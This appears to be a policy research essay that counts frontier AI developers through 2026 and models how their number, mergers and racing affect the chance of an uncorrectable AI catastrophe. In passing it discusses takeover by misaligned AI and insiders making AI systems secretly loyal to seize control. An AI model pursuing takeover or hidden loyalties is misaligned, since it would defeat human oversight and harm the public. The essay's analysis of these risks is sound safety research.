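The 2023 count leaves out Stability AI, because its qualifying model was adapted from Meta's Llama 2, and Inflection, because it has no score. Inflection would almost certainly have qualified, since models from Meta and Alibaba qualified with much lower scores than GPT-4's. Eight may therefore be a better figure.

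Seven or eight is still a loose count for 2023, because progress was slower then. Models without reasoning training improved by only about 6 points a year, so a 14-point gap represented more than two years of progress. Only Anthropic was within 6 points of GPT-4.

The later counts depend less on the choice of rule. Another way to count developers no more than a year behind is to include those that had matched the best model of twelve months earlier. Nine developers had passed GPT-4's score by the end of 2024, eight had passed o1's by the end of 2025, and ten had passed GPT-5's by August 2026. The 14-point rule gives the same totals and the same developers.

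Whether a particular developer qualifies is less certain. At the end of 2024, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral each qualified by less than half a point, so a 13-point rule would have given six developers instead of nine. Microsoft qualified through Phi-4, a small 14-billion-parameter model, about a year before it began its own frontier programme. In August 2026, the Chinese developer MiniMax missed qualifying by less than a point.

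Epoch AI warns that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to do well on tests, which would make them look closer to the frontier than they are. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Thinking Machines release open weights, but taking three points off each of their August scores would remove only Thinking Machines from the count. The count may also be missing some developers that belong in it, because ByteDance, Xiaomi and Microsoft's MAI models had no scores.

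The count rises more sharply with a narrower window of 7 points, or about six months of recent progress. Two developers qualified at the end of 2023 (OpenAI and Anthropic), only OpenAI at the end of 2024, three at the end of 2025, and six in August 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, Google, Alibaba and xAI). The group close behind the leaders therefore grew, as did the group a year behind.

The count for December 2026 is probably lower than August's. Since August, Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if the two companies had only kept to Epoch AI's trend, a developer would have needed a score of about 155 to be counted by early December. Z.ai's and Thinking Machines' August models would fall below that score, and Meta's and DeepSeek's would exceed it by less than half a point. Most developers have also released newer models, but those models'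 scores are not strictly comparable with the table because Epoch AI changed its statistical method on 4 November.

All these counts use released models. Anthropic has disclosed results for three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2. OpenAI also has a stronger unreleased model. Fewer developers would be within a year of the frontier if it were measured by the leaders' internal models.

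### How computing power is divided

A developer with a fortieth of another's chips counts the same as the other in a simple total. The effective number of developers allows for such differences. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

*effective number = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)*

Five developers with equal shares give an effective number of 5. If one of them had nearly everything, it would be close to 1.

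Epoch AI has estimated the computing power that five American developers use for research, training and serving customers. The table gives its central estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent ranges for 2025.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Range for 2025 | Share of the five, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 26% |
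| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 16% |
| xAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 10% |

The squared shares for 2025 add up to about 0.222, which gives an effective number of 4.5, compared with 4.6 for 2024. The five developers' combined computing power more than quadrupled during the year, but their shares stayed about as even as before.

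The difference between 4.6 and 4.5 is much smaller than the errors in the estimates. Epoch AI works out OpenAI's number of chips from the electrical power the company has disclosed. For Anthropic's power in 2025, it relied mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo about its rival. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on guesses about how much of each parent company's computing goes to AI research and products rather than to advertising or cloud customers. If DeepMind's figure were at the top of its range, the effective number for 2025 would be 4.1.

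A fixed list of five developers cannot show new entrants, and the effective number cannot exceed 5 however many appear. Epoch AI (2026) chose these five partly because it knows the American industry best, and it leaves out the leading Chinese developers for now. It also does not know how much computing power Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own models.

Adding small developers might not raise the effective number of developers much, because their shares become tiny when squared. Five more developers with 100,000 H100-equivalents each would double the actual number but raise the effective number only from 4.5 to 5.2. A merger between OpenAI and Google DeepMind would cut the effective number from 4.5 to 2.7.

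These shares have probably changed since then. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic, including all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX had expanded enough by mid-2026 that xAI still had about 1.1 million left for itself. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share was growing, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In Epoch AI's illustration, the two start with 20 per cent and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples. They would then have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five, so the industry would consolidate even if every other developer survived.

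Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. The number of frontier developers therefore depends partly on a few chip owners, several of which train competing models.

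### Losses against entries

The table brings the counts together, leaving out developers after they stopped frontier training.

| Measure | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that have trained a model with 10^25 FLOP | 3 | 10 | 11 (mid-year) | at least 14 (late in the year) |
| Developers within a tenth of the largest known run | at least 3 | at least 10 | 5 (mid-year) | no comparable list |
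| Developers within 14 ECI points of the leader | 7 | 9 | 8 | 10 (August) |
| Developers within 7 ECI points of the leader | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 (August) |
| Effective number among five American developers | – | 4.6 | 4.5 | – |
| Share of AI computing power owned by five companies | 63% (early 2024) | – | 71% | – |

The 14-point capability count gives the most useful balance, because it rises with the frontier and doesn't penalise developers for training efficiently. Between the end of 2023 and August 2026 it lost 01.AI, which stopped, and Mistral, which fell behind but still trains models. It gained xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Thinking Machines:

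*7 − 2 + 5 = 10*

The index has no score for Inflection's models or Microsoft's recent ones, so both companies have to be placed by judgement. Inflection belongs in the starting total and among the losses. Microsoft belongs among the entrants if MAI-Base-2 is as good as its early results suggest. With both included, 8 developers at the start, minus 3 losses, plus 6 entrants, gives 11. Starting the count before Google's merger would add at most one to both the starting total and the losses, so the result would still be 11.

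Adept, Character.AI, Aleph Alpha and Baichuan do not affect this balance, because Baichuan's best scored model was more than 20 points behind GPT-4 at the end of 2023 and the other three have no scores. Counting every company that pretrained its own large models would give seven losses: these four, Inflection, 01.AI and one of Google's two groups. This looser standard would also add at least eight entrants: xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI, Microsoft, Amazon and Xiaomi. 01.AI and Baichuan were both founded in 2023, so their entries and losses cancel out in a count that begins before then.

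Acquisitions and staff deals therefore explain little of the change in these totals. Developers mostly joined or left the count because of how quickly they improved, and Meta did both within two years. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) found a similar pattern in the wider AI supply chain. It examined 25 leading companies and about 80 significant mergers and acquisitions, and found that companies had expanded within their own markets mainly by growing, not by buying competitors.

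## How the number of developers bears on the risk of an uncorrectable failure

Suppose that developers make *n* critical attempts and that each has the same chance, *p*, of ending in an uncorrectable failure. Suppose also that one attempt's result has no bearing on another's, and that a single failure means catastrophe. The chance that all the attempts succeed is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the risk of at least one failure is:

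*risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of an uncorrectable failure, the risk of at least one such failure is 46 per cent over twelve attempts and 23 per cent over five. Going from twelve developers to five therefore halves the risk, provided each makes one attempt. If the five make three attempts each, the risk over fifteen attempts is 54 per cent, higher than with twelve developers making one each. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses the phrase "global Russian roulette" for a race in which several powers each accept some chance of losing control.

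### How much depends on p

These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because nobody knows p. The table shows how the total risk changes with it.

| Chance that each attempt fails | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 12 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 11% | 14% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 46% | 54% |
| 25% | 25% | 76% | 97% | 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.999% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

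Going from twelve attempts to five helps most when each attempt has about a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe, where it cuts the total risk by 31 percentage points. It helps much less when that chance is very low or very high. Yudkowsky thinks that an attempt made with anything like present methods would almost certainly fail. If the chance of catastrophe is 90 per cent per attempt, going from twelve to five raises the chance of escaping it from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky has little reason to care about mergers, except as a step towards stopping altogether.

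Published estimates of AI risk vary widely. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent, and a 25 per cent estimate from the forecasting group Samotsvety for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The AI Futures Project, another forecasting group, gives 75 per cent for development at full speed. These estimates are for the total risk, so they can't be used as values of p. If the total came from twelve independent attempts, a total risk of 10 per cent would imply that p is a little under 1 per cent, 25 per cent would imply 2.4 per cent, and 75 per cent would imply 11 per cent.

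### Flaws that developers share

Attempts are unlikely to be independent, because frontier developers use similar network designs, hire one another's researchers and sometimes train on the outputs of other developers' models. If any flaw in one attempt were present in all of them, they would all fail or all succeed, and the risk would stay at 5 per cent however many attempts there were.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. If about half of each attempt's 5 per cent risk came from a flaw that all developers share and the rest from each developer's own mistakes, twelve attempts would carry a 29 per cent risk and five would carry a 14 per cent risk.

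Uncertainty about alignment can have the same effect as a shared flaw. Someone who puts p at 5 per cent may mean that alignment is probably easy, with a one-in-twenty chance that it is too hard for anyone. On that view, the risk is 5 per cent however many developers make the attempt.

Shared flaws may also encourage developers to release systems without testing them first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system immediately or test it privately first. The first to release gains a larger share of the market, an advantage that is most valuable if both systems prove safe, because an unsafe rival would have to withdraw anyway. The more alike the systems are, the more likely it is that if one is safe, the other is too, and the more tempting it is to skip testing. Similarity could therefore make each attempt more dangerous,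 even if it also makes the number of attempts matter less.

Choi and colleagues also find that a firm may wait to learn from its rival's release, especially if private testing is unreliable. But in their model a firm can withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe. That isn't possible with a critical attempt, so developers can learn from one another this way only before anyone reaches the critical level.

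### When the first success protects everyone

The formula leaves out the order of the attempts. Suppose that developers make them one after another, and that the first safe system can prevent later failures, perhaps by finding and stopping dangerous projects. Then only the first attempt matters, and the risk is 5 per cent whether one developer or eleven follow.

Even unreliable protection has a large effect on the risk. If each safe system has a 50 per cent chance of making the world secure, the risk is 9.5 per cent with twelve attempts and 9.3 per cent with five. If that chance is only 10 per cent, the risk is 29 per cent with twelve attempts and 19 per cent with five.

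When protection is likely, which developer goes first matters more than how many follow. If the most careful developer has a 2 per cent chance of failure and the least careful 20 per cent, the risk could differ tenfold depending on which goes first. A merger that put the most careful developer ahead would reduce the risk even if the number of attempts stayed the same.

This kind of protection gives the system's owner enormous power, because the system can stop everyone else's attempts. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests ways to prevent such dominance, including making the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best model. That would limit the leader's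 power, but it would also keep rivals close enough to make critical attempts of their own.

### The race to the precipice

Rivalry may also change p by giving developers a reason to neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, which recent papers on AI races still cite.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, the most skilled team usually wins. When µ is small, a team can greatly improve its chance of winning by choosing a lower s.

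In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

They first suppose that nobody knows any team's skill, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when:

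*s = µ ÷ (e × n)*

If this value is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams rises. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win without reducing safety, so it expects to lose less by reducing it, but its expected gain stays the same.

When every team knows the others' skill, the most skilled team wins, and its lead over the second team determines how safe it is. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by the size of the lead. It gives up when overtaking would leave it no better off than letting the leader win, which happens when the leader's safety equals the lead divided by e. The leader can therefore be more careful the further ahead it is.

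The table applies the paper's formulas with enmity at its maximum of 1. Each cell gives the risk of disaster with two teams and then with five.

| Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 80% | 67% → 83% | 67% → 83% |
| 4 | 0% → 20% | 8% → 33% | 23% → 45% |
| 10 | 0% → 0% | 1.3% → 0.5% | 10% → 22% |

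In the AI race modelled in "Racing to the Precipice", extra teams usually increase the danger of a disaster. They can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill, because only unskilled teams then take risks, and adding teams makes it less likely that the best one is unskilled. The paper also finds, to its authors' surprise, that the danger generally rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's skill. When enmity between teams is milder, however, it can be safer for them to know everyone's skill than only their own. "Racing to the Precipice" concludes that encouraging teams to merge would be the most useful way to reduce their number.

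This race ends when somebody builds the first AI, so there is only one critical attempt. Extra teams make that attempt less safe but do not add further attempts. In reality, extra teams could both make attempts less safe and add more of them.

### What later models change

In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) question two assumptions in *Racing to the Precipice*: that the tiniest lead guarantees victory, and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. They study two competitors and let luck affect who wins. Knowing a rival's skill then often reduces the danger, because competitors who discover that they are far apart in skill compete less, though those who discover that they are close still cut corners. The danger rises if the loser's AI can also do harm, partly because weaker competitors take more risks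 and partly because each relies on the other's precautions.

A clear leader may be less reassuring than *Racing to the Precipice* implies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. The finding is exploratory and the game was simple, but the result suggests that a merger could make other developers more reckless by leaving them further behind.

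The risk also depends on what rivals know about each other's conduct. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each stop development permanently. If the danger is high enough relative to the profits, and each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither continues beyond a certain point, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and do the same. If each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, both may continue until disaster strikes. The advice to keep rivals from learning about each other therefore applies, at most, to their skill.

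A second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. In this model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms keep their newest AI systems hidden for a time, because a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This is a practical concern in 2026 because OpenAI and Anthropic both have stronger systems than the ones they sell.

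*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to modelling consolidation itself. It divides a fixed pool of resources among different numbers of firms and finds that as the number of firms rises, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. Above a certain number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect these firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. When there are few firms, giving each more resources may improve safety.

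Gan quantifies the effect of racing with a model in which laboratories divide their computing power among research on more capable AI, safety work and serving customers. The model runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Gan sets the risk with three laboratories at 75 per cent, using the AI Futures Project's estimate, and then varies the number of laboratories.

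| Laboratories | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

For these figures, Gan assumes that the number of laboratories does not affect the total risk at any given pace, so the differences come entirely from how hard the laboratories race. Going from five laboratories to four makes no difference, because they already spend as much on research as the model allows. In a separate calculation, each laboratory adds a fixed risk of its own, so the total also rises with the number of laboratories.

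The numbers depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. If the market rewarded a head start half as strongly, the risk with three laboratories would be 49 per cent, slightly lower than the table's figure for two. The more robust result is that an agreement among three laboratories reduces the risk far more than a merger that leaves two racing.

### What a merger does to each attempt

In most of these models, each developer is less hasty when it has fewer rivals. But a merger can also pool chips and researchers, as Google's did in 2023, which can bring the critical point nearer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always hastens AGI, even when it also makes AGI safer.

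That speed could cancel the benefit of having fewer developers, because in Gan's model a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to 36 per cent of what it would have been. At that rate, going from twelve attempts to five would bring no benefit if the pooled programmes reached the critical point about ten months earlier. If they reached it a year earlier, the risk would be 51 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the original twelve. Gan derived the rate from a judgement by the AI Futures Project about how much a safety regime would help, so the ten-month figure is only a rough guide.

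Pooling resources doesn't always speed up development, as Gemini's delays in 2026 suggest. Forethought points out that a single large project would probably be more bureaucratic, and that having fewer projects could reduce innovation.

A smaller group should find it easier to agree to slow down. If each developer has a 90 per cent chance of joining an agreement and keeping to it, the chance that all of them do so is 59 per cent in a group of five but only 28 per cent in a group of twelve. One developer that stays out can leave the risk much higher. When one of Gan's three laboratories slows to the common limit alone, the other two reduce their research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing, and the risk falls to 57 per cent instead of 6 per cent.

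Reducing the number of developers has a limited advantage if mergers happen only within one country. If the American developers combined, they would still need an agreement with several Chinese developers that are some months behind. Forethought thinks combining all Western projects might even prompt China to centralise and speed up its own.

A merger can also make one company's mistake more consequential. Choi and colleagues note that if hospitals and banks all rely on a few AI systems, a fault in one system could disrupt many of these institutions at once. And if the leading developer has no rival of similar strength, nobody else may have a system capable of limiting the damage.

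### The case for keeping several developers

Under the formula, a single failure is a catastrophe. Carlsmith raises the possibility that any safe system could contain all the unsafe ones. In that case, a catastrophe would require every attempt to fail, and the risk would be pⁿ. If p is 5 per cent, adding a second independent developer would then cut the risk from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, whereas under the original assumption it would raise the risk to almost 10 per cent. Much of the disagreement about whether more developers are good or bad is therefore about whether one safe system could contain the unsafe ones.

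If one developer's failure is enough to cause irreversible harm, using different safety methods at the critical level can be harmful, because it creates more separate ways to fail. Variety helps at that level if one developer's success is enough to prevent the harm, since it makes it less likely that all developers fail together. Before the critical level, variety is useful in either case, because developers can compare methods on weaker systems and abandon the ones that don't work.

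Forethought's main objection to a single Western project is that it would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor, would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, and would probably work very closely with the American government. Insiders could also more easily make AI systems secretly loyal to themselves, because fewer outside experts could detect it. In the extreme case, a small group might use such systems to seize permanent control.

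Competitors also have a reason to examine each other's systems, expose bad practice and publish safety research to look more responsible. Forethought calls this a race to the top. The Civitas Institute, a think tank, argues that competition can produce well-aligned AI if customers understand the risks and benefits of different products. It says this understanding is arguably improving as researchers share findings and California requires developers to disclose some safety information.

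This argument is more convincing for everyday faults than for catastrophic ones. Customers can notice that a chatbot gives bad advice and switch to another. But they have no experience of an uncorrectable failure to draw on, and most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product.

Supporters of a single project can reply that its rules could limit its power. Forethought itself suggests a project that would do only pretraining and safety testing and share its models with private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. This would reduce the number of frontier attempts without reducing the number of sellers. But such limits would be set by policy, so a powerful project could abandon them, whereas a company with strong rivals has to compete to survive.

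Security is another argument for having fewer projects, because somebody could steal a model from any of them. The thief can then make an additional attempt, probably with fewer precautions. A single project could spend more on protecting its models, though it would also be a more attractive target.

Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good. It stresses that this is very uncertain, and it puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who thought the danger much greater could accept the same arguments and reach the opposite conclusion. The concern about power is also weaker for a fall from twelve developers to five, which would still leave several companies able to check one another.

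### Repeated training runs and deployments

If each of five developers makes more than 2.4 times as many attempts as each of twelve would have made, the five make more attempts in total.

This could easily happen. OpenAI has trained 13 models since GPT-3.5, and five American developers more than quadrupled their combined computing power in 2025. Competition also pushes developers to keep training, because they have to keep releasing better models to stay among those offering the best combinations of quality and price. The OECD found that the number of developers in this group had risen from two to eight in three years, but that each stayed in it for only a few months.

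Successive models from one developer are not fully independent, because they share much of their data, software and staff. If five developers make three attempts each, and a developer's attempts always succeed or fail together, a 5 per cent chance of an uncorrectable failure per attempt gives a 23 per cent chance of at least one. If all fifteen attempts are independent, the chance is 54 per cent. The true figure is probably between these, since a more capable successor may fail where the earlier model was safe.

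Counting training runs can also overstate the risk. Gan ties the risk of training to the amount of new capability gained, so ten small steps carry about as much risk as one large step to the same level. By that measure, a developer adds little risk by training many similar models but a lot by continuing to push capability beyond the critical level.

Gan includes a second danger, that a powerful system fails after training, which builds up each month the system is in use. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each month adds up to about 11 per cent over a year. If twelve developers each ran such a system for one year, the total risk would be 76 per cent. If five developers each ran one for three years, it would be 83 per cent. Safety research could lower the monthly danger over that time, and developers could withdraw systems that showed warning signs.

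Developers could not withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone who had downloaded it could keep running and modifying it. A later merger would not affect those copies.
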